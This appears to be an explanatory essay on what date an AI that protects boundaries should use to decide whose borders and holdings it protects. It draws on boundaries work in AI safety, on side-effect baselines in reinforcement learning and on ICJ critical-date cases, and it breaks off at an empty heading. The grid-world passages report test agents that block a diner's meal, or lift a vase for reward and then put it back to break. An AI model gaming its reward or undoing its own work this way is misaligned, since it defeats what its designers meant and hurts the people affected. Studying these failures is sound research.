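# Choosing the date whose borders and holdings an AI should protect, and preventing a rush to grab before it

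## What an AI that protects boundaries would protect, and why it needs a date

A boundary-preserving AI is one whose rules forbid it to violate the boundaries of people, organisations or states, or one that stops others from violating them. A handful of AI safety researchers developed the idea, mostly between 2022 and 2024. They hoped that a short list of boundaries would be far easier to write down than everything people value, and would still rule out the worst things a powerful AI could do, such as killing people or taking control of their minds.

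A human body has a fairly clear boundary, but the boundaries of a province or a farm are much less clear because borders move and property changes hands. Whoever tells an AI to protect them has to decide whose they were, and on what date.

### Boundaries before preferences

Most plans for making AI safe involve learning human preferences and building a system that serves them. Preferences are hard to work with because people contradict themselves and one another, they change their minds, and an outsider can only guess from their behaviour what they want. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) starts from boundaries instead. By a boundary he means a membrane in a loose sense, something that separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence round a family's yard, a firewall, the gap between two social groups that keep apart,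 and a national border. He warns that not every constraint or social norm counts, because the separation has to be a feature of the world and not just the opinion of whoever is inside it.

Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Chris Lakin, who wrote much of the explanatory material on the idea, suggests why that might work. An AI could respect a bacterium just by not disrupting its membrane, without having to work out what the bacterium wants.

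There is some mathematics behind this. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside: someone who already knows the state of the inside and of the blanket learns nothing more about what the inside will do next by looking at the world beyond. Write V for the inside, B for the boundary, E for the environment and t for the time step. In simplified form, a perfect blanket has

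I(V at t+1 ; E at t | V at t, B at t) = 0,

where I is the information that the outside carries about the inside's next state, over and above what V and B already reveal. Real boundaries only come close to zero. Lakin treats a rise in this quantity, which he calls infiltration, as the measure of a violation.

Critch also uses boundaries in bargaining theory, which predicts the deal two parties will strike from what each would get if talks failed, known as the disagreement point. The theory usually treats this point as fixed, but in practice one side can threaten what the other would fall back on. Critch argues that people have a stable fallback only where something protects it, as the walls of a home and the customs around them do. A boundary therefore determines what each side would have if talks failed, which matters a great deal when someone has just moved the boundary.

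### A few rules in place of all of ethics

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and became director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, built a safety plan around the concept of boundaries. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that there is some set of features of the world's future, each scored at zero or below, which people can understand, and that keeping every score near zero is feasible and would make a catastrophe very unlikely. Boundary violations were his leading candidate for these features.

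Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) illustrates this hope with an analogy. You can be sure your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. The same post also shows how little the rules would cover. An AI of this kind could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer happens inside the body's own boundary.

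Davidad wanted an AI to do more than avoid violating boundaries itself. In posts that Lakin gathered in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023), he describes a "night watchman", a single AI with power over all the others that guarantees everyone a basic level of security and does nothing else. People could have their own AI systems, and the watchman would keep them from going to war. Its score would be that of the worst-off citizen, which is zero if nobody suffers a boundary violation or falls short of "baseline access to natural resources", and negative otherwise. Lakin disagreed with giving an AI the job of minimising violations in this way.

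The proposal has weaknesses. A commenter asked davidad whether destroying all of a person's food sources, without touching the person's body, would pierce the membrane. He replied that it almost surely would not, so an AI would also need a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food. He called manipulative advertising a weak point of the concept. A reviewer of Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) thought that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea. Davidad's own hopes have also shifted. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), a dialogue with an interviewer who goes by Vals, he expects AI development by default to converge on systems with broadly good values, and puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent. Anyone who wants a powerful AI to keep the peace between states still has to choose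 the date whose borders it should protect.

### From membranes to borders

Lakin explains the membrane picture with three examples. A bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, a human mind keeps its integrity only while it can fend off manipulation, and a nation stays sovereign only while nobody invades. This seems right about what boundaries do for the things inside them, but it is less helpful for finding the boundary.

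You can find a cell's membrane with a microscope, without knowing anything about the cell's past. But two farms can have identical fences even if one farmer bought the land and the other drove out the neighbours last week. Inspecting the fences won't distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies entirely in the past. Similarly, you can observe where a country's soldiers stand and whose police people obey, but that doesn't settle whether the soldiers ought to be there.

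A guarded border is a physical fact too, but physical facts alone favour whoever is in control. A month after a province is invaded, the old capital no longer has much influence there, and the invader's checkpoints do the screening. The Markov-blanket test would very likely pick out the front line as the boundary.

Critch describes wars as fights over a boundary violation, or over which new boundaries will exist afterwards. He also offers three questions for finding a party's protected fallback. Is there already a physically strong membrane? If not, does a social convention protect one? If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's membranes behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which side they would be on? In the invaded province, the first question favours the occupier. The second has two answers, since each side has its own convention. The third might well yield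 a rule about dates, but Critch does not pursue this.

Commenters on Critch's post noticed the difficulty. One asked how the idea would handle "spurious" boundaries, such as national borders that don't match the people living inside them, and another joked about setting a boundary by claiming the entire territory of Israel. A third quoted the economist David Friedman, who holds that property rests on points of mutual expectation, where each person respects the line because they expect everyone else to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is deeply controversial whether boundaries in general belong to the structure of the world or to human practices and conventions. The controversy is milder for title to land, because hardly anyone thinks that examining the land itself could show who owns it.

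### Three dates

A holding is anything a party controls that could be protected, such as territory, land, a fishing quota, an orbital slot or computing capacity. A freeze is the point from which an AI, or any other authority, protects holdings against further taking. Every freeze involves three dates that are easy to confuse. For example, a group of governments might build an AI to protect borders.

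- The *baseline date* is the moment whose holdings the freeze protects. The AI is to guard the borders that stood on 31 December 2029.
- The *announcement date* is the day people learn of the freeze. The governments publish the rule on 1 March 2030.
- The *effective date* is the day the freeze starts to bind. The AI begins enforcing on 1 January 2031.

Suppose an army takes a valley in June 2030. Under this rule the valley goes back, because on the baseline date it belonged to someone else. Now change one thing and let the baseline fall on the effective date, 1 January 2031. The army keeps the valley, and everybody who read the announcement had ten months in which to take one. (A baseline may also move forward with time instead of standing still.)

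### Two ways to go wrong

One error is to protect recent seizures. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gave killing Hitler in 1940 as an example of a boundary violation that most people would approve of. On 1 July of that year, German troops held Warsaw and Paris, and an AI that froze the lines of control that day would have kept them there. Davidad wrote that his watchman should defend everyone's boundaries, including those of aggressors, but whether that is fair depends on which boundaries count as the aggressor's. A baseline of August 1939 would give back Warsaw and Paris but leave Prague under German control.

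The damage goes beyond the land itself, because protected holdings set the fallback in later negotiations. Take two neighbouring states that each earn 30 from their own land and could earn 100 between them under a trade deal. The best-known bargaining solution, John Nash's, picks the shares x and y that maximise

(x − d₁)(y − d₂), with x + y = 100,

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. With fallbacks of 30 each, the states split the 100 evenly. Then the first state seizes land worth 10 a year, and the AI protects that land as its own. The fallbacks are now 40 and 20, and the solution gives 60 to the first state and 40 to the second. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general: as long as the AI protects the stolen land, the thief bargains from a stronger position.

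The other error is to provoke new seizures. If people know that whatever they hold on some future date will be protected permanently, they have a reason to take more before then. Announcing the date can therefore cause seizures that nobody had planned.

A late baseline can produce both errors, but either can occur without the other. A freeze that protects today's borders and arrives without warning ratifies recent conquests, but it doesn't provoke new ones because nobody had time to react. If there have been no recent conquests, a freeze announced a year ahead has none to ratify but can still set off a rush to seize territory. Moving the baseline to a date before the announcement helps with both problems, but the further back it goes, the more people it forces out of places where they have lived for years.

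### How little the boundaries writers say about dates

In the main posts that set out the proposal, Critch, davidad and Lakin name no baseline date and give no rule for choosing one. Lakin suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property, but does not say as of what date. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between Lakin and davidad, discusses time only as a technical matter, not as a way to decide whose claim to land is older. Davidad finds the formalism's single global clock inadequate and would prefer an ordering of causes and effects.

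The dialogue's main concern hardly requires a date, because nobody has to consult history to know that a living person's body belongs to that person. The dialogue lists nations and institutions as a "maybe", after humans, plants and animals. The lack of a date becomes a problem when the list of protected things grows to include territory and property, or when the AI has to decide which of two armies is the attacker.

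Still, the posts imply some dates. Davidad's example of the minimum good his plan should secure is that everyone keep access to enough resources for "at least their previous standard of living", but he doesn't say previous to what. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue proposed building systems to match "current legally protected boundaries", which means whatever the law protects when the system starts up.

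A commenter asked whether enclosing a person's house in concrete with the person inside would pierce that person's membrane. Davidad answered that it probably would, but that if the person was already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete would make no further difference. This follows from his definition, under which a violation is a change for the worse compared with what would have happened without the action. For territory, the baseline would be the moment just before the AI acts. Anything people had lost by then would be part of that baseline, and taking it back from the new holder may look like the violation. An AI built on this definition would therefore have a very late date that nobody had deliberately chosen.

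### Why a wrong date might stay wrong

Value lock-in occurs when a set of values, or a division of shares, becomes very hard ever to change. People have usually been able to undo bad borders through revolt, reconquest, sanctions, court rulings or negotiation, though often with terrible suffering. An AI strong enough to stop all wars would, by design, prevent anyone from changing borders by force, including a party robbed just before the baseline date.

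Parties could still negotiate. But in *Acausal normalcy*, Critch defines respect for a boundary as approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. If the AI treats the wrong party as the holder, correcting the mistake requires the consent of the party that gained from it, and that party is also in the better position if negotiation fails.

Davidad did worry about lock-in. He thought designers could give an AI's plans a time limit, perhaps some number of decades, and that the founding coalition should weigh the harm of lock-in over that period against the time needed to solve the harder problem of fully aligning AI with human values. Such a limit would help if the AI's instructions were mistaken, but it would help less with a mistaken baseline, because by the time it expired a generation would have grown up on the disputed land, and the families who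 lost it would be asking for the removal of people who had taken nothing.

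## Fixed, rolling and retroactive baselines

A machine can't do much with the instruction "protect what people rightfully hold". It needs a rule that starts from a record of past holdings and yields a list of whom to protect today. Write H(t) for the map of who held what on day t, and P(t) for the map the AI protects on day t. The simplest rules are these:

- *Fixed*: P(t) = H(b), where the baseline date b never changes.
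- *Rolling*: P(t) = H(t − k), where k is a lag. With a lag of five years, the AI always protects the map of five years ago.
- *Retroactive*: P(t) = H(b) again, but b lies before the announcement date.

A retroactive date is usually fixed as well, and differs only in that it has already passed when people hear of it.

Taken literally, the rolling rule can repeatedly return stolen property to the thief. Suppose a thief seizes a field at the start of June 2030, and the AI begins work on 1 January 2031 and gives the field back to its owner. In June 2035 the map of five years ago shows the thief in possession, so the AI gives the thief the field for seven months. It does the same in 2040. A usable version protects whoever has held a thing for k years without a break, and if the present holder hasn't, it protects the last party who did.

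The table applies the rules to three events in June 2030, after the freeze is announced in March 2030 and before it takes effect on 1 January 2031.

| Event in June 2030 | Fixed at 1 January 2031 | Rolling, five years | Retroactive to 31 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour seizes a field | The neighbour keeps it | The owner gets it back, unless the neighbour manages to hold it until June 2035 | The owner gets it back |
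| The owner sells a field | The buyer keeps it | The seller can reclaim it until June 2035 | The seller gets it back, and has the money too |
| A river shifts and moves the boundary | The new bank is the line | The old bank is the line until June 2035, then the new one | The old bank is the line |

Two of the rules undo an honest sale. A date alone can't tell a sale from a theft, because on both maps a field has simply changed hands. The AI therefore needs a ledger as well:

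P(t) = H(b) + every transfer since b that the previous holder agreed to.

The fixed rule also needs the ledger, because without it nobody could sell anything after 1 January 2031. Keeping the ledger takes real work, because someone has to decide whether each transfer was voluntary, for example when a farmer signed with soldiers in the yard.

Besides choosing a date, designers have to decide whether a boundary along a river moves with the water. If the map describes the boundary as "the river", it moves whatever date they pick. If the map gives coordinates, the line stays put, and one farmer ends up with a strip on the far bank when the river shifts.

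### The same choice in toy worlds

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, met a small version of this problem in the late 2010s. Such an agent has no reason to spare anything its reward leaves out. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room will walk through a vase if the vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list everything the robot mustn't break, so several groups tried a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave their agent a total reward which, in simplified form, is

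r − β · d(s_t, s'_t).

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state of the world now, s'_t is a baseline state, d is the distance between the two, and β sets how much the distance matters. They considered three candidates for s'_t:

- The *starting state*, meaning the world as it stood when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
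- The *stepwise inaction* baseline, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step, with all its earlier actions left in place.

The starting state is a fixed baseline, and stepwise inaction is a rolling one with a one-step lag. The inaction baseline is a hybrid, because it branches off at a fixed moment but lets everyone else's actions continue from there. None of them is retroactive. They all take the world as the agent found it, so they treat the results of a theft from the year before as given.

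The distance d also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states s, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, so it costs more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation. Their penalty adds up |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| over a set of side goals i, where Q_i measures how well the agent could still do at goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. The goals can be random. Five of them were enough to make the agent careful in small test worlds.

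### Sushi and vases

To test the baselines, Krakovna and colleagues built grid worlds a few squares wide. One is a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish travels along the belt, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two option-based measures, the agent took the dish off the belt. Once somebody eats the sushi, the starting state is gone for good, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop that. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour, those agents scored 0. An agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8. (A cruder distance measure avoided the failure only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.)

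Blocking other people's changes is plainly a fault in a restaurant robot, but it is the job of an AI that polices borders. Davidad's night watchman is supposed to stop the neighbour's army but let the diner eat the sushi. A comparison with the starting state treats the two alike because it lacks the ledger described earlier.

In the other world, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent lifted the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a robot that rescues items from the rubbish and then throws them away again. Some versions of the agent did not put the vase back. Undiscounted reachability penalises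 only lost options and ignores how long a route takes, so agents using it received no penalty for lifting the vase and had nothing to undo.

The problem is worse with territory. Suppose an AI turns back an invasion in 2032. In the world where it never acted, the invader holds the province, and the real map differs more from that world's map with each year of peace. An AI rewarded only once, when it rescued the province, would have a reason to let the invader back in. Rewarding it for every year the province stays free would fix this. Krakovna later proposed roughly the same fix for the vase.

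The inaction baseline also has a practical problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in a chaotic environment any action makes the real world diverge from the imagined world in which the agent did nothing. The agent then either does nothing, because every action counts as a huge impact, or has a penalty so light that it no longer restrains it. Once an AI has kept the peace for twenty years, I doubt anyone could work out where the borders would have been without it.

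### What the stepwise baseline forgets

The stepwise baseline passed both tests with every distance measure. It penalizes the agent only once for each change, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its own good work. It also doesn't penalize the agent for what the diner does. For a while researchers considered it the best baseline available.

The weakness of a rolling baseline is that it treats whatever has already happened as normal. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is in mid-air and will break if the agent does nothing. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the agent gets no penalty when the vase lands. The usual fix is to simulate the future at the moment of each action and penalize the predicted damage immediately. This works for the dropped vase, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*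 (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that it doesn't work in general. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. The agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty stands whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, doing nothing carries it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent has already been penalized for that outcome, and braking now counts as a deviation from the baseline. Similarly, if an army is halfway across a border and the AI measures its impact against what happens when it does nothing, the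 fall of the province is the default and stopping the army counts as the impact.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start, and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own work. The blog post also suggests a hybrid that runs from the start but resets each time the agent earns a reward. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline permits closing the door but prevents putting the vase back on the belt, since both undo the agent's own action. They also noted that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an AI that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash.

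A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether the baseline should have a value of its own, since the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes somebody's death. Krakovna answered that the baseline only represents what happens by default and is used to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Turner asked how you would know what should happen.

The analogy with borders fails here because a side-effect baseline is used to work out what the agent changed, while a baseline date for territory is used to decide who ought to have the land. *Conservative Agency* pairs each baseline with an assumption about how the world gets into a state worth preserving: it was already in that state at the start, outside processes are bringing it there, or those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Any of these assumptions is reasonable for a tidy living room, but applying one to a province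 taken last spring presupposes an answer to who ought to have it.

### Recent work

Researchers haven't settled on a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that the side-effects literature uses a baseline to measure impact, not as a standard for judging how well an agent performs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews the same three candidate baselines and adopts stepwise inaction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds a version of attainable utility preservation into an agent meant to accept shutdown, and defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. The agent therefore compares each action with the present state, so its baseline is a rolling one that retains almost nothing of earlier states.

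In other recent work, the designer chooses the reference point. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication, with medication as the reference. Choosing surgery every time gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Switching to medication for the second decision lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm. If surgery were the reference, the outcomes would be the same, but the patients who did worse on medication would count as harmed instead.

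*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, lets a contract specify the "no-op" against which to measure an action's effects. Specifying the baseline in advance seems sensible for borders too, because a party that can choose it after the event will choose one that suits them. For agents built on language models, though, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied unwanted side effects when evaluating a finished model, for instance by watching for risky actions with simulated tools. Training penalties with explicit baselines come mainly from older work on grid worlds.

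### Taking land in small slices

A rolling baseline is open to a slow thief. Suppose a farmer keeps shifting a fence onto the neighbour's land, and write x(t) for how far it has moved by year t, in metres. No survey is exact, so the AI has to tolerate some error, say θ. The fixed and rolling rules then give different tests:

Fixed: step in when x(t) − x(b) > θ.

Rolling: step in when x(t) − x(t − k) > θ.

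Under a rolling test with a lag of k years and a tolerance of θ metres, a farmer who moves a fence v metres a year always passes if v·k is no more than θ. Over T years, the farmer can gain up to θT/k metres. With a tolerance of one metre and a lag of one year, that is 30 metres in 30 years, or 1.5 hectares along a 500-metre fence. The fixed rule, with the same tolerance, limits the total gain to one metre.

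The forgetting alone doesn't make it worthwhile to split a grab into small shifts. If the AI had no tolerance and penalised the farmer in proportion to each shift, thirty shifts of one metre would carry the same total penalty as one shift of 30 metres. Splitting helps the farmer when the penalty for a small shift is less than its proportional share of the penalty for a large one. For example, if the penalty grows with the square of the shift, splitting a grab into n equal shifts divides the total penalty by n. If each shift falls within a tolerance, the total penalty is zero.

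I expect any real enforcer to tolerate small violations. It won't send drones to settle a dispute over a fence post, and a state that has lost one hilltop may well decide that a hilltop isn't worth a war, then decide the same about the next one. Diplomats call taking territory in such small steps salami slicing. It works on human governments for much the same reason, since each new complaint is measured from the line everyone tolerated last year.

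A longer lag slows the thief. With a ten-year lag, the farmer gains 3 metres in 30 years instead of 30 metres. But a thief who takes a large piece of land at once can keep it by holding on for the length of the lag, so a party with good lawyers and a slow court could wait that long. (The law sometimes deliberately grants ownership after long possession, but it sets conditions, such as that the possession be open.) The ledger described earlier is more reliable, because its reference line moves when the neighbour agrees to move it, and never just because time has passed. The drawback is that somebody may have built a house on the strip in the meantime.

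### When the coast itself moves

International lawyers have recently had to choose between a moving line and a fixed one in a case where no one has seized anything. In the law of the sea, a "baseline" is the line from which states measure their maritime zones, usually the low-water line along the coast. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a state can claim exclusive rights to fish and seabed resources out to 200 nautical miles from its baseline. As seas rise, the low-water line retreats and small islands may disappear.

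If a state's legal baseline moves with the coast, its maritime zone shrinks as the coast recedes. A single inhabited islet, far from any other land, supports a circle of sea of about 430,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Germany. Under a moving baseline, the state could lose that whole area when the islet is submerged, so it would have a reason to pour concrete around the islet just to keep its fishing rights. If the baseline stays where the state's published charts put it, the state keeps the zone without having to build anything.

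UNCLOS doesn't settle the matter. *Sea-Level Rise and Maritime Boundaries*, an article on these gaps, traces how states' views developed at the United Nations between 2018 and 2024. The question then came before the International Court of Justice in the proceedings that led to its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Verfassungsblog reports that the Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat, the Bahamas and Australia were among those that argued for stable lines, and that the Court also took note of state practice and of work by two expert bodies, the International Law Association and the UN's International Law Commission.

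The Court largely favored stability. A University of Auckland commentary reports its finding that when climate-related sea-level rise changes the coast, UNCLOS does not require states to update the charts or coordinates for lines they have already established in accordance with the convention. The opinion is advisory, so it doesn't bind states as a judgment would, but it carries a lot of weight.

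The finding has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to adapt it for an AI. It protects only maritime lines that were lawful to begin with, so a state can't draw an extravagant chart and then appeal to stability. It also removes the duty to update lines without, as far as these accounts go, forbidding updates. A state whose coast retreats can keep its old chart, while a state whose coast grows, say from river silt, might still publish a new one. If so, the line can move outward but never has to move inward, and foreign fishing fleets lose the open sea they would otherwise have gained.

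According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report* (2025), the Court also said that an existing state would not necessarily lose its statehood if it lost one of its constituent elements. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* adds that the International Law Commission's study group had concluded that peoples cannot lose the continuity of their statehood without their consent. An AI that protects holdings would need some rule like this, because otherwise a submerged country's fishing grounds would have no owner.

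The cause of the change matters as much here as with the field. The Court's finding concerns a coast that retreats because the sea has risen. If a neighbour dredged the islet away instead, the coordinates on the chart would be the same, so an AI that checked only the coordinates would miss the theft.

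## Fixing the date when a territory is already disputed

A fixed, rolling or retroactive baseline requires a map of who held what on the chosen date. Someone can draw that map for most farms and borders. For a disputed island, each government usually has its own map, and both may have spent decades trying to change the situation on the island to match it. Choosing a date settles little when each side can argue that it already owned the island by then.

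International courts deal with this by setting a critical date, the day after which the parties' acts normally stop counting towards title. Lawyers usually trace the idea to the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration. Unlike a baseline date, which protects whoever held the territory that day, a critical date leaves the judges to decide who had the better claim, based on everything that happened up to then, sometimes over several centuries. An army that landed a week before the critical date would not win the territory by its presence alone.

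### How judges use the date

The judges first look for a treaty that settles who owns the territory. If they find one, it normally outweighs anything either side has done there. If they don't, they turn to *effectivités*, acts that show a state exercising authority over the territory, such as issuing licences, trying criminals or collecting taxes. The state must have intended to act as sovereign and actually done so, although for a tiny uninhabited island the judges will accept very little evidence of this.

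To decide which of the two states' acts in a disputed territory to count, a court searches letters, protests, maps and minutes for the date when the dispute "crystallised", which means when the two sides first took clearly opposite positions on who owned that particular place. The court normally disregards acts after that date. In *Territorial and Maritime Dispute* (2007), a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice explained that a state that already has a claim to argue may be acting only to strengthen it.

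There is one exception. Later acts still count if they are a "normal continuation of prior acts" and the state didn't do them to improve its legal position. If c is the critical date, an act on day t counts when

t ≤ c, or the act continues what the state was doing before c and does not have that purpose.

A coastguard's patrols of a disputed reef still count as evidence for its country's claim if they continue monthly patrols it has run for thirty years, but not if it started them a month after a rival country protested.

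### Turtle eggs, lighthouses and a diving resort

The usual wording of the exception comes from paragraph 135 of the ICJ's *Sovereignty over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan* (2002), a case between Indonesia and Malaysia over two small islands off the north-east coast of Borneo. Ligitan is mostly sand. Sipadan covers 0.13 square kilometres and had no permanent residents until the 1980s, when it became a scuba-diving resort.

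In the 1960s Indonesia and Malaysia began licensing companies to look for oil in the waters off Borneo. The northern edge of Indonesia's 1966 licence and the southern edge of Malaysia's 1968 licence lay about one nautical mile apart. In 1969 the two governments met to divide the seabed, and each claimed both islands during the talks. On 22 September they exchanged letters which, according to Indonesia, bound both to leave the situation on the islands unchanged. In October they agreed on a seabed boundary that left out the area east of Borneo. The ICJ took 1969 as the year the dispute crystallised but didn't name a day.

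No treaty settled who owned the islands. Indonesia relied on an Anglo-Dutch convention of 1891, which drew a line along latitude 4°10′ north, and both islands lie south of it. The judges found that this line stopped at the east coast of Sebatik, an island beside Borneo, and did not extend out to sea. Malaysia claimed to have inherited the islands from the Sultan of Sulu by way of Spain, the United States and Britain, but it couldn't prove that title had passed down this way. The judges therefore decided the case by looking at who had administered the islands.

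Indonesia had little evidence for its claim. In 1921 a Dutch destroyer, the *Lynx*, sent a party ashore on Sipadan and flew its seaplane over Ligitan. But the *Lynx* was hunting pirates with the British navy, and nothing in its commander's report suggested that he thought the islands were Dutch. Indonesian fishermen had long worked the surrounding waters, but the acts of private people count only if they are done under official authority. Indonesia's 1960 law listing the points from which it measured its national waters left out both islands.

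Malaysia's evidence included rules on collecting turtle eggs. In 1917 the British authorities in North Borneo, which later became part of Malaysia, passed an ordinance to control the taking of turtles and their eggs, and they included Sipadan in a reserve for collecting them. Officials settled disputes over the eggs, and in 1954 a district officer issued a turtle licence that named both Sipadan and Ligitan. The authorities also made Sipadan a bird sanctuary in 1933 and built lighthouses on Sipadan in 1962 and Ligitan in 1963. Lighthouses don't normally prove sovereignty, since anyone may want to keep ships off the rocks, but on very small islands they can count as evidence of it.

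The judges called these acts "modest in number" but noted that they were varied and covered many years, and that neither the Dutch nor the Indonesians had ever objected. Malaysia won by sixteen votes to one.

### Excluding later acts or discounting them

By the time the case reached the ICJ, Malaysia had also published maps showing the islands as Malaysian, and tourist facilities had been built on Sipadan. Indonesia had protested each time. It argued that the letters of 1969 had "legally neutralized" both claims, so nothing either side did afterwards could matter.

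Malaysia answered that the critical date affects how much weight evidence gets more than whether judges may consider it. It argued that a tribunal could always consider an activity that began before the date and continued after it. It also said that dive tourism had developed when the sport became popular, and that Malaysia had taken on a sovereign's duties by protecting the island's environment and meeting visitors' basic needs.

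The ICJ's answer falls between the two positions. The court said that it "cannot take into consideration" later acts, which is a rule about admissibility, but it made an exception for the normal continuation of earlier acts. It also said that it would "primarily" analyse acts from before 1969, which does not fully exclude later ones. It never ruled on whether the resort was a normal continuation, because the evidence about the turtle eggs, the birds and the lighthouses was enough to decide the case.

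The difference between discounting later acts and excluding them matters a lot for an AI that has to apply the rule to many disputes. If the AI counts later acts at a tenth of their normal weight, a state that wants an island only has to do ten times as much, and a rich state can afford to. Excluding later acts altogether removes the reward for doing more, but it sometimes means ignoring genuine evidence.

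### Rival dates, and more than one date

Some disputes have an obvious starting day. On 10 July 1931 Norway issued a decree claiming sovereignty over Eastern Greenland, and the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, used that day as the critical date. Denmark, which had long claimed all of Greenland, won the case. Roach (2011), in *International Legal Rules for Deciding Sovereignty Disputes*, quotes the court's remark that no other power had claimed Greenland before 1931.

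There was no such decree in the Minquiers and Ecrehos case, which concerned two groups of islets and rocks in the English Channel. France proposed 1839 as the critical date, when it signed a convention on oyster fishing with Britain. Britain proposed 29 December 1950, when the two countries agreed to take the case to court. Each choice of date also affected which evidence would count, since France's would have excluded as evidence everything Britain had done on the islets after 1839.

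The ICJ's 1953 judgment accepted neither date. In 1839 the two countries were disputing oyster fishing and had not linked it to ownership of the islets. The dispute over ownership began when France first claimed the Ecrehos in 1886 and the Minquiers in 1888. The judges also considered later acts, because much of the activity on the islets had developed gradually before the dispute and had continued "without interruption and in a similar manner". But they excluded anything a party had done to improve its legal position, and they awarded both groups to Britain.

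Miyoshi (2015), in *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute*, recounts the argument by Britain's counsel that events after the critical date can't change who owned the islands on that date, but can be used as evidence of who did. This seems right. If a farmer is still paying rent on a field in 2031, that is decent evidence that he was a tenant in 2030.

One case can also have more than one critical date. Nicaragua argued that its whole dispute with Honduras began in 1977, when the two governments exchanged letters about drawing a maritime boundary. The ICJ disagreed, because the letters contained no conflicting claims. It dated the dispute over the maritime line to March 1982, when Nicaraguan patrols captured Honduran fishing boats and Honduras protested. It dated the dispute over four small islands in the same waters to 21 March 2001, when Nicaragua first mentioned them, in a written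 pleading.

Bekker and Stanic (2007) note in *The ICJ Awards Sovereignty over Four Caribbean Sea Islands to Honduras* that Nicaragua brought the case in December 1999. For more than a year after Nicaragua sued over the surrounding sea, Honduras's acts on the islands could therefore still count. With a critical date of 1977, the judges would have had to disregard much of what Honduras had done there. They unanimously awarded Honduras all four islands.

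The ICJ's *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008) also has two critical dates. In 1979 Malaysia published a map that put Pedra Branca, an island in the Straits of Singapore, in Malaysian waters, and Singapore protested on 14 February 1980. The ICJ took the day of the protest as the critical date for the island. For the two smaller features, Middle Rocks and South Ledge, it took 6 February 1993, when Singapore first brought them into the discussion.

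Malaysia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the same protest note as the moment when Singapore "first laid claim" to the island, which would make Singapore a late challenger to an old title. The judges found that the Sultanate of Johor, Malaysia's predecessor, had originally owned Pedra Branca, but that title had passed to Singapore by 1980 through the two sides' conduct. Malaysia kept Middle Rocks, and South Ledge went to whichever state owned the waters around it.

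### Half a century on Mbanié

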